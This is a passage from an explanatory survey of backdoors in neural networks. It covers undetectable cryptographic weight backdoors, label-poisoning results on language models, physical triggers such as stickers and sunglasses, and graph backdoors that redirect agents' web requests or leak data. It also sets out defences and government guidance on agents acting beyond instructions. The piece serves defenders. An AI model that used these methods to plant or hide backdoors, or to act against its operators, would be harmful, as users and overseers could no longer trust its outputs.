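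The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from an ordinary bell curve. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity. Adding a secret key to the input shifts the contents of every bracket by about one half, which reverses the sign of every cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. The total therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

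Telling the two distributions apart would require solving certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible and base new encryption standards on them. A second result covers a one-layer network that uses a more common function than the cosine, and assumes instead that a certain kind of hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to find.

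These are weight backdoors because the attacker changes only the random numbers. The graph would therefore match a clean reference. Even a build record proving that the trainer ran the right program on the right data might not help unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from.

The results don't cover most real models, because developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept and don't show whether the hidden regularity would survive further training of the random weights. The key is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any input.

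Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine network, people without the key can change the model's answer more efficiently than the attacker can with it. If so, the backdoor would be undetectable but would give its owner no advantage over anyone else.

Childress and colleagues cite Goldwasser's paper for the claim that even full access to a model may not make detection reliable. That is correct for these one-layer networks, but it isn't a theorem about the models people download from a hub.

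### Undetectable even with unlimited computing

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets the attacker change an input a great deal while the model's output stays almost the same. Unlike the backdoors described so far, it doesn't let the attacker choose the answer.

The model's first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, A, which turns n values into a smaller number, m. The attacker has a secret list z, made up of 1s and −1s, for which A·z is almost zero. Then, for any input x,

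A·(x + z) = A·x + A·z ≈ A·x

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers either way, so they give nearly the same output.

Suppose A has a single row, (3, −5, 2.01), and z is (1, 1, 1). The input (10, 20, 30) gives 30 − 100 + 60.3 = −9.7. Adding z changes the input to (11, 21, 31) and the result to 33 − 105 + 62.31 = −9.69. Anyone could find this z by trying all eight combinations of signs, but a small image with 784 pixels, and one number for each pixel, has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

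An attacker could use this to make a face-recognition system treat two different images as the same person, or to stop a filter from noticing that a file has changed. These examples are hypothetical. The paper's demonstration used pictures of ankle boots.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the model:

- The first layer is random, reduces the number of values, and stays frozen during training.
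- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Under these conditions, the complete backdoored model, including every weight, has almost the same probability distribution as an honest one. The two distributions differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. If the difference were 0.01, the best possible test would correctly identify which of the two models it had been given 50.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper calls the backdoor statistically undetectable because this limit applies to every test, however much computing power it uses.

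A separate part of the theorem shows that nobody without z can feasibly find two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. This part does assume that computing power is limited and that the same kind of lattice problem as before is hard to solve.

The researchers tested it on a single layer with 100 inputs, and measured how close to zero A·z was. They compared the secret list with the best that three search algorithms could find:

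| Values after the first layer | With the secret list | Best result without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The attacker's results are 200 to 400 million times closer to zero, but Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong. A tester with unlimited computing power could tell such a layer from one without a backdoor. The researchers think it plausible that no practical test could, but leave the question open. One standard check for unusual random numbers found nothing wrong.

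The paper also describes a small model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Its first layer reduces 784 values to 256, and the square root of 256/784 is about 0.57. If the bound were exactly 0.57, it would allow a test to be right up to 79 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't calculate the true figure for this model, so the demonstration shows that the backdoor works but not that it is undetectable at that size.

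The assumptions exclude most downloaded models. A typical image classifier has a trained first layer, and its last step reduces hundreds of values to a few category scores, which breaks the rule about shrinking differences. The demonstration model therefore outputs a longer list of numbers describing each image, and a separate classifier uses that list to choose a category.

Bogdanov and colleagues mention another construction, from 2024, that covers more kinds of network and some language models. It relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. A user who found one in an ordinary classifier would have good reason to reject the classifier.

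### Backdoors planted through poisoned labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data, as in *BadNets*, cannot create a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct.

To install the rule, the attacker gives the training program a number of examples, some with the trigger and some without, and the program produces a model that tells them apart. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

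Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than guessing when the secret made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. It is about working out the full rule from those examples, and doesn't guarantee that a backdoor can be detected without them. A company with a clean-looking model and no incidents is still in the same position as the bank with its spot-checks.

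It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly, control the random numbers used in training, or change the graph. Someone who edits the graph doesn't need the model to learn anything, so they can add a signature check that the model couldn't learn from any amount of poisoned data.

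## What changes when the trigger is a physical object?

Someone who uploads an image to a model can set every pixel in it. But a camera in a car or above a door takes its own pictures, so an attacker has to put an object in front of it, such as a sticker, a pair of glasses or a sign. *CIS-BA* (2025) calls pixel patches impractical against real-time detection for this reason. Testing changes too, because a set of recorded images contains the object only if somebody thought to photograph it.

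### From object to pixels

The same object produces different pixels in every photograph. Suppose a square sticker is 50 pixels wide when the camera is 2 metres away. At 10 metres it is 10 pixels wide, and covers 100 pixels instead of 2,500. From 60 degrees to one side, it looks half as wide. Shade darkens the sticker, and a street lamp changes its colour. Movement or poor focus blurs its edges, and compression discards fine detail. Software then shrinks the photograph to fit the model. If a picture 4,000 pixels wide is reduced to 224 pixels, the 50-pixel sticker becomes less than 3 pixels wide.

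In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trigger's size and position affect a weight backdoor in an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and labels it. They trained the detector to respond to a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner. The attack worked up to 87 per cent of the time at that size, and less often when they enlarged or shrank the patch. Position mattered far more. With patches 10 to 40 pixels wide, the attack succeeded only about 4 per cent of the time on average across 144 positions in the image. They designed their own attack to overcome this, using a mug they had photographed from several angles.

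Some cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues write in *MOBA* that digital triggers often fail against lidar because they don't account for how different materials reflect the laser.

### Stickers, sunglasses and faces

For the street-sign results in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues added the triggers to the images digitally. The paper also includes one example with a real object, in which the model misread a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it. This example shows that a physical object can work as a trigger, but not how reliably.

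Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) reported the first large test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. They trained face recognisers on data in which a quarter of the photographs showed one of the objects and had a false name. Two of the defences they tried were Neural Cleanse, the trigger inversion tool, and STRIP, which checks individual inputs while the model runs.

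| Object | Attack success (VGG16 network) | Backdoored models flagged by Neural Cleanse | Triggered photographs caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 10% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 98% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| Earrings | 69% | Not tested | Not tested |

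The paper claims a success rate above 90 per cent for every object except earrings. That is true of two of the three networks, but in the third, white tape reached a rate of only 81 per cent. The paper also understates the backdoors' effect on clean accuracy, which it calls negligible. The dot-sticker backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 99 or 100 per cent to 90 per cent in two networks, and a user who knew what accuracy to expect might have questioned the drop.

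Earrings worked badly as triggers because face recognisers rely mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings sit outside it. When the researchers edited the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose to 99 per cent, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, it fell from 99 to 81 per cent. A graph backdoor may not have this weakness, since its trigger detector can examine any part of the picture.

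Poor image quality did little to prevent the attack. When the researchers blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise, sunglasses and bandanas still set off the backdoor after the distortion had noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary faces.

All the photographs came from one phone, and the same volunteers appeared in the training and test photographs. The success rates therefore don't show what would happen with a stranger or a different camera.

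The defences failed for related reasons. STRIP blends each input with other images and flags it if the model's answer stays the same, as it would if a bright digital patch were still visible. A bandana fades into the other image, so the answer can change and STRIP can miss the trigger. Two other defences search the training data for photographs that produce unusual values inside the network. They caught only 41 to 54 per cent of the poisoned photographs, because a network that already recognises sunglasses processes them much like any other feature.

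A later defence searches for an object instead of a patch. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tested it on a compromised face recogniser with triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The method included the right object in its top five candidates 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for simple brute force. This would help an investigator with a suspect model, but it leaves about one trigger in four unidentified.

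Checking the labels in the training data may not reveal a backdoor either. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) planted backdoors in face and animal classifiers using a few correctly labelled images with changes too small to see.

### Road signs and object detectors

Object detectors matter more for driving, and their cameras capture objects at a wider range of distances. Al-Sarawi, Nepal and Abbott (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, used natural objects as triggers for a "cloaking" backdoor, which stops a detector from reporting a person in view. They tested four detectors on 19 videos and found that the backdoor still worked when movement, distance, angle and lighting changed. The videos contain about 11,800 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of videos is a better measure of how varied the test was.

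Whether a backdoor trained on digital triggers will respond to real ones seems to depend on the task. Wenger and colleagues trained a backdoor with digitally added sunglasses and bandanas and found that real ones set it off. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found a large gap between digital and real triggers on road signs. They trained detectors to overlook any sign with a blue square on it, then tested them on digital squares and on photographs of signs with real ones. The table compares their attack with an older one, UBA.

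| Detector | New attack, digital | New attack, real | UBA, digital | UBA, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 15.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 28.0% | 27.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 38.1% |

The new attack lost 13 to 34 percentage points. The camera may not explain the whole drop, because the real signs also came from a different dataset. An attack that hides three in five signs is still a serious danger on the road, because a driver may need the system to see one particular sign.

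Success rates for attacks that change a sign's label need more careful reading, because a detector can draw two boxes around one sign and give them different labels. With an earlier attack, Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's label on 94.1 per cent of the real signs, but it also reported the correct label on 99.0 per cent of them. A car's response would depend on which label its software acted on. With the new attack, the attacker's label appeared on 89.8 per cent of signs and the correct one on only 26.8 per cent.

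Dunnett and colleagues also fine-tuned the detectors on 50 or 100 clean images. In most cases, the disappearance attack still worked more than 40 per cent of the time.

### How much variation can a graph backdoor tolerate?

The backdoors above are all in the weights and learned from their training images to handle variation. A graph backdoor handles only the variation that its trigger detector was built to accept.

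The detector in HiddenLayer's first image classifier accepted only 18 of 16.7 million colours, because it required a red value of at least 250, a green value of at most 2 and a blue value of 0. A red sticker photographed indoors might come out as (200, 40, 45), which fails all three thresholds. Ring and Divyanshu gave their security-camera model an even stricter detector and tested it with squares added digitally. Langford and colleagues also used a digital trigger, a checkerboard, in their experiments, and described a licence-plate sticker only as a scenario.

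An attacker could make the detector more tolerant. If it accepted any colour within 40 steps of (200, 40, 45) in each value, it would accept 81³, or 531,441, colours, about 3 per cent of all possible colours. It would then recognise the sticker in many photographs, but red coats and brake lights could set it off too. Requiring a particular shape would exclude some of them, but the detector would then miss the sticker when it is tilted or partly hidden. In principle, a graph backdoor that works through a camera should also fire on more scenes without the trigger, which gives testers more chances to notice it.

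This argument is based on reasoning, but one experiment provides measurements for part of it. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) added graph backdoors to finished models of the kind phone apps use. The trigger detector was a small neural network trained separately to recognise an object. The researchers asked 30 people to take 12 photographs each, with trigger objects they made or found themselves. The last column below is calculated from the percentages in the paper.

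| Trigger | Photographs with the trigger that set off the detector | Photographs without it that set off the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 2 of 86 |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 1 of 86 |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 10 of 86 |

At least one published graph backdoor has worked through ordinary cameras and in real apps. A traffic-sign app read a stop sign with a sticker on it as "no stopping", and an app that identifies banknotes for blind people read a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.

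Li and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can hardly avoid false firings without missing more real triggers. They tested each detector at one setting, so their figures show this trade-off for three objects but not how it changes as a single detector becomes stricter or looser.

Li and colleagues also found that adding the alert-icon detector lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points on 2,000 ordinary images. They call this almost unnoticeable, which is probably right for overall accuracy, but counting how often the model gives each label might reveal more. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 68.9 to 68.0 per cent, a loss of 18 correct answers. If the detector's false firings caused the loss, as they believe, all 18 images received the attacker's chosen label. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so an average category has two images in a test of 2,000, and a label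 that turned up some 20 times should stand out.

The detector in *DeepPayload* has 30,625 weights of its own, which retraining could change, so the argument that a graph backdoor survives any retraining doesn't apply to it. This hardly matters on a phone, where users run the model exactly as supplied.

HiddenLayer's backdoor, which hides a person from the model's output whenever a cup is in view, also works through a camera, according to a video demonstration that gives no success rates. The backdoor works with cups at different sizes and angles because the model already recognises them. But cups are so common that anybody who tested the model on footage of an office kitchen would see people missing from its output.

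### Designing a physical test

A tester can stage the objects deliberately. The basic method is to photograph a scene twice with the camera that the model will use, once with the object and once without, and check whether the answer changes. Testing 100 objects at 5 distances, 5 angles and 4 lighting conditions takes

100 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 photographs

plus the matching pictures without the objects. At 20 seconds each, the 10,000 would take about 56 hours, and repeating them in ten different scenes would take ten times as long.

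That plan takes 100 photographs of each object, which is more than a strong trigger needs. The handwritten letter in *DeepPayload* worked 58.1 per cent of the time. If each photograph were an independent attempt, the chance that ten would all miss the backdoor would be 0.419¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. The tester could therefore cover 1,000 objects with ten photographs each for the same effort. Weaker triggers need more photographs. UBA achieved 15.4 per cent on real signs with FCOS, and on the same assumption ten photographs would miss that backdoor 19 per cent of the time. Failures also tend to cluster, since an object too far away in one photograph is too far away in the next, so the ten should include close views in good light.

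The photographs cover only the objects on the list, however the tester divides them. "Sticker" is one entry, but stickers come in many designs, and a backdoor triggered by a smiling-face sticker may not respond to a blue square one. The trigger may also be a combination of objects. A list of 100 objects contains 4,950 pairs, which would need 495,000 photographs under the original plan. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions between objects as the trigger, so a tester could photograph every object involved and still miss the trigger.

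Pasting pictures of objects into recorded images lets testers try more possible triggers. In the table of road-sign results, digital squares set off every backdoor more often than real ones did, so pasting may be the more sensitive test for some backdoors. But Dunnett and colleagues also tested Morph, an attack designed to use photographs of real triggers in training. When Morph changed a sign's label, it did better with real squares on all four detectors. Pasted objects are useful for a first pass, but the most likely triggers still need to be tested with real photographs.

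Sunglasses make a face harder to recognise, so they can change a model's answer even when it has no backdoor. Testing a second model from an unrelated source helps to separate these cases. If sunglasses change both models' answers, the likely cause is the hidden eyes. If only one model's answers change, and it gives the same wrong name for everyone who wears them, the tester has good reason to inspect that model's graph.

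Comparing a model's outputs on altered versions of the same image can also help once the model is in use. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, 2025) describes TRACE, which alters the foreground and background of each image and measures how much the detector's confidence varies. Dunnett and colleagues explain that objects carrying a trigger tend to keep an unusually steady score when the background changes. TRACE improved on earlier defences by 30 per cent, measured by AUC. A graph backdoor that returned fixed scores would presumably look steady too, if the alterations left its trigger intact.

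Reviewing errors from everyday use can turn up an object that nobody put on the list. If a door camera gives the same wrong name to several visitors, a reviewer can look for something they were all wearing, then test the camera with someone else wearing it. This works only if the system keeps its images as well as its answers, and if somebody notices the error. A camera that misses a person produces no alert, so the reviewer has to sample the recordings in which the model found nobody.

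## What can be done with a model that cannot be cleared?

A user can scan a model, inspect its graph and test it for weeks, and still not know whether it has a backdoor. If another model does the same job, the simplest response is to use it instead. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued jointly with seven other national agencies, recommends using trusted and reputable providers where possible. A user who needs the doubtful model can defend against a backdoor without finding it, by replacing the model's graph, disturbing the trigger, checking the model's answers or limiting what those answers can affect.

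### Keeping the weights and replacing the graph

A user who discards the supplied graph also discards any backdoor in it. The weights are the expensive part of a model, and the user can keep them:

1. Identify the exact version of the architecture from the model's documentation or settings file.
2. Get the code for that architecture from a source unconnected with the download, such as the original developer or a widely used library.
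3. Read the weights from the supplied file as plain arrays of numbers, without running any code or graph that came with them.
4. Load each array into the matching layer, and stop if an array is missing, left over or the wrong shape.
5. Run the supplied model (in isolation) and the rebuilt one on the same ordinary inputs, and compare their scores.
6. Export the rebuilt model with a trusted tool and use only that copy.

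The tampered goldfish classifier computes (1 − d(x))·f(x) + d(x)·t. The trusted code contains the layers that compute f, but nothing that computes d or t. The rebuilt model therefore returns f(x) for every input, and a photograph of a dog gets the scores (1, 6, 2) whether or not it contains the trigger. An array left over at step 4 is worth inspecting because it may hold a trigger pattern or the weights of a learned trigger detector.

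The weights should work in the clean graph, just as clean weights worked in the backdoored graphs that Langford and colleagues built. If a leaky detector was present during training, the weights may have adapted to the leak, which could make the rebuilt model slightly less accurate.

Rebuilding the graph doesn't remove a weight backdoor. In a *BadNets* model, the backdoor is in the weights, which are copied into the new graph. The user then has a known graph but still has unknown weights. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wants organisations to evaluate "open source" AI systems differently from open source software. One reason to treat them differently is that independent reviewers can read architecture code line by line but can't read weights that way.

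NCSC-NZ recommends weight-only formats or "immutable graph formats" as protection against malicious code that runs when a model is loaded. Only a weight-only format helps against a graph backdoor, and only if the architecture code comes from somewhere else. An immutable graph would preserve the attacker's branch.

The user also has to replace every component that has a graph. Briglia and colleagues consider an attacker who alters a shared part of an image-and-text model, such as the text encoder. A user who rebuilt the image half but kept the supplied code for the text half would leave that backdoor in place.

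Rebuilding the graph of a well-known architecture takes little effort, since it requires some engineering time but no training. It also removes all the backdoor branches at once. Childress and colleagues warn that cutting out a suspicious branch may leave others in place, and they advise defenders to keep testing and cutting until the attack stops working.

Some models cannot be rebuilt. If nobody has published the architecture, there is no trusted code to load the weights into. If the publisher released only a compiled model, the original weights may not be recoverable from it, because compilers can merge several steps into one. For example, many different sets of original constants could be merged into 0.1x + 0.2.

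Altered operators cause a less obvious problem. Published versions of ResNet18 differ in the stride of some convolutions (the number of pixels a filter moves at each step). Stride doesn't affect the shape of the weight arrays, so the weights load into the wrong version without an error, but the model then computes a different function. The comparison at step 5 would expose the mismatch, but it wouldn't show whether the publisher had a good reason to change the operators.

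The main objection to rebuilding is that the user must then trust the new code and the tools that process it. A compromised compiler could add a branch to the rebuilt model at step 6, so Childress and colleagues recommend checking the graph again after each build.

A user who has already deployed the supplied model should keep a copy for investigation. Running stored inputs through both versions can reveal past attacks, because their outputs should match except for small rounding differences. If only the supplied model labels a photograph "goldfish", that photograph probably contains the trigger.

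### Adding layers around the model

If rebuilding is impossible, the user can leave the graph unchanged and alter its input instead. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that graph backdoors that survive retraining mostly read the raw input. Altering that input may therefore disable them. Langford and colleagues use this idea in a defence called a weight sandbox, which adds one learned layer before the model and another after it.

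In the image example, the layer in front is a convolution that processes one pixel at a time and mixes its colour values. If it outputs three colours again, training has to learn only 12 numbers. Suppose training sets the new red value to 0.9 times the old red plus 0.1 times the old green. A pure red pixel then reaches the model with a red value of 229.5 instead of 255. The security camera's backdoor, which requires exactly 255, would no longer respond.

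The layer at the end mixes the model's category scores. It can't recover the correct answer once the backdoor has fired, because the backdoor replaces the scores with the same fixed list for every photograph. The layer may change which wrong answer comes out, but if the user starts from a working model, it must still map "goldfish" scores to the "goldfish" label to preserve accuracy, so the attacker would probably still get the intended label.

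Langford and colleagues report testing the sandbox on their own backdoors, but they give no attack success rates or accuracy numbers. The accompanying figure contains only the code for the two layers. Their descriptions of the results also differ. In one passage they write that the sandbox "effectively disrupts" the backdoors while preserving accuracy, but in another they mention "minor degradation" and describe the backdoor as partially disabled. A user can't tell from this how often the trigger would still work.

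They also report no test against an attacker who expects the sandbox. This is a serious gap because the backdoor is still in the model, and the defence depends on the attacker not knowing how the new layer changes the trigger. An attacker with a copy of the layer could calculate that change. A layer that treats each pixel separately leaves shapes where they were, so it may not disturb a detector that looks for a shape rather than exact colours. It also can't hide the trigger from a detector that reads the model's own output, like the one Langford and colleagues put in GoogLeNet.

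The sandbox requires labelled data and some training. If the new layer initially passes images through unchanged, training is unlikely to change it much, because the model already works well with those images. The user should therefore check how much the layer alters images before relying on it.

### Changing the input

A simpler defence needs no training and changes each input, for instance by adding noise, resizing an image or rewording a prompt. Childress and colleagues write that noise can break triggers that need an exact match, but that more robust backdoors survive it.

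The security camera shows how well this can work. Its trigger consists of 12 colour values, each of which must be exactly 0 or 255. Suppose software adds −1, 0 or +1 at random to every value in the image, and keeps the results between 0 and 255. A value of 255 stays the same two times in three, because it can't rise to 256, and the same goes for a value of 0. The chance that all 12 stay the same is

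(2/3)¹² ≈ 0.008

or about once in 130 images. An intruder who needs to stay hidden from a video camera would gain little from that. An attacker who needs only one success, such as opening a door, could keep trying. Squeezing all colour values into the range from 5 to 250 would stop this particular backdoor completely, since no pixel could be pure red, but an attacker who expected a fixed change could allow for it in advance.

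The defence assumes that the trigger is more fragile than the information the model needs. This is often false when the trigger is a physical object. Sunglasses, for example, set off Wenger and colleagues' weight backdoors even in blurred photographs. The assumption is also false for HiddenLayer's backdoor that activates when the model recognises a German shepherd, because the trigger still works after any change that leaves the dog recognisable.

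Combining answers from several altered versions of an input can strengthen the defence. Childress and colleagues describe GraphProt, a defence for models that classify networks, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It runs the model on several reduced versions of each network and combines the results. GraphProt cut attack success by up to 90 per cent across six datasets, with a 1 to 2 per cent loss in accuracy. The 90 per cent is a best case, and the attacks altered the data being classified, so the result provides little evidence about backdoors in a model's own graph. Running the model several times per input also multiplies the computation needed.

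### Running a second model

The user can also run another model beside the doubtful one and examine cases where their outputs differ. NCSC-NZ recommends a version of this for training, in which developers build several models for the same problem and investigate any whose outputs differ sharply from the rest. It adds that the method may be impractical in lower-risk situations because of the extra complexity and resources involved.

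Most disagreements have nothing to do with a backdoor, because two honest models make different mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 3 per cent of ordinary inputs and the system handles 100,000 inputs a day:

100,000 × 0.03 = 3,000 cases to review each day

Reviewing the day's 3,000 cases at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours. If an attacker sends ten triggered photographs that day and the second model classifies them correctly, all ten will be among the cases, but only about one case in 300 will be an attack.

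Reviewing a random tenth of the cases would take two and a half hours and have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten triggered photographs. If an attacker sent only one, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. A better way to save time is to review only the disagreements that affect a decision. For a security camera, whether one model detects a person and the other doesn't matters more than a disagreement over the breed of a dog.

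Some systems can skip the review and act only when both models agree. A door that opens only if two face recognisers give the same name would resist a backdoor in either one, but it would also turn away more legitimate visitors.

For language models, software has to compare decisions rather than wording, since two models rarely use the same words. For example, it could check whether both request the same tool with the same web address.

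This defence can expose weight backdoors as well as graph backdoors, but it fails if both models have the same backdoor. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model are not independent, even if different companies published them. Models from unrelated developers can still share a poisoned dataset, and a malicious compiler could add the same branch to both. The second model should therefore come from a different developer and, where possible, run on different software. Running a second model roughly doubles the computing cost, and people must also be paid to review the disagreements.

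### Limits outside the model

Separate software can also limit the effects of the model's output. Against HiddenLayer's backdoor that redirects web requests, a program between the model and the network could refuse every request to an address that isn't on a permitted list. The backdoor could still rewrite the address, but the request would not reach the attacker.

This works only if every request passes through the program and the model can't edit the list. The program must also check which server each request would contact. Divyanshu notes that the rewritten address contained the original one as a parameter, so a filter that only searched the text for a permitted name would have let it through. Other kinds of traffic need limits too. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) concerns a language model that leaks data through DNS, the system that looks up the network addresses of websites.

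The program can also store any passwords or access keys and add them to a request after approving it, so the model never has them to leak.

Three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, now recommend such limits for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that the agencies published on 16 October 2026. The practices include giving agents as little access as possible and sending network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too.

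The same document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. It treats the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, because an attacker is behind them. A company that plans only for control incidents could therefore be unprepared for a backdoor, so its ordinary cybersecurity plan needs to cover backdoors too.

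*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, covers organisations that deploy agents as well as those that build them. According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and lists excessive access and untested third-party software among the risks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended human approval for high-impact actions. The approver needs to see the action itself, because the model's description may be false.

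*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) suggests that high-impact changes made by code-writing models should come with evidence that they meet stated security rules. It argues that training a model to write secure code can't replace outside checks, because that model could be poisoned too.

A list of permitted addresses is easy to run, but somebody has to maintain it, and it will block some legitimate requests. A short list is no use for an assistant that must be able to read any page on the web. The gateway's log can still help there, because a backdoor that redirects every request would make the same unfamiliar server appear repeatedly.

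Limits of this kind can be designed for other backdoors, but each leaves something uncovered:

| What the backdoor does | Limit outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects web requests | List of permitted addresses | Misuse of a permitted site |
| Copies data between users in a batch | One request at a time, with nothing kept between requests | Wrong answers to a triggered request |
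| Makes a camera overlook a person | Separate motion sensor that can also raise the alarm | A person whom both miss |
| Approves bad loans | Daily cap on automatic approvals | Bad loans below the cap |

Processing requests one at a time is less efficient than batching them, so an operator who can prove that the graph keeps users' data separate would do better to rely on that proof.

A wrong answer that looks ordinary is the hardest outcome to block. Software that checks only whether an answer is permitted would accept "goldfish", which is a valid label, and "nobody there", which a security camera reports most of the time.

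The user can still limit the damage from such answers. Suppose a bank lets its model approve at most 20 loans a day without human review, each for no more than £5,000. A backdoor that made the model approve fraudulent applications up to that limit could expose the bank to £100,000 of bad loans a day. The bank may learn of the fraud only when the borrowers fail to pay. If that takes 90 days, the exposure could reach £9 million, so the bank also needs to have a person check a random sample of approved loans.
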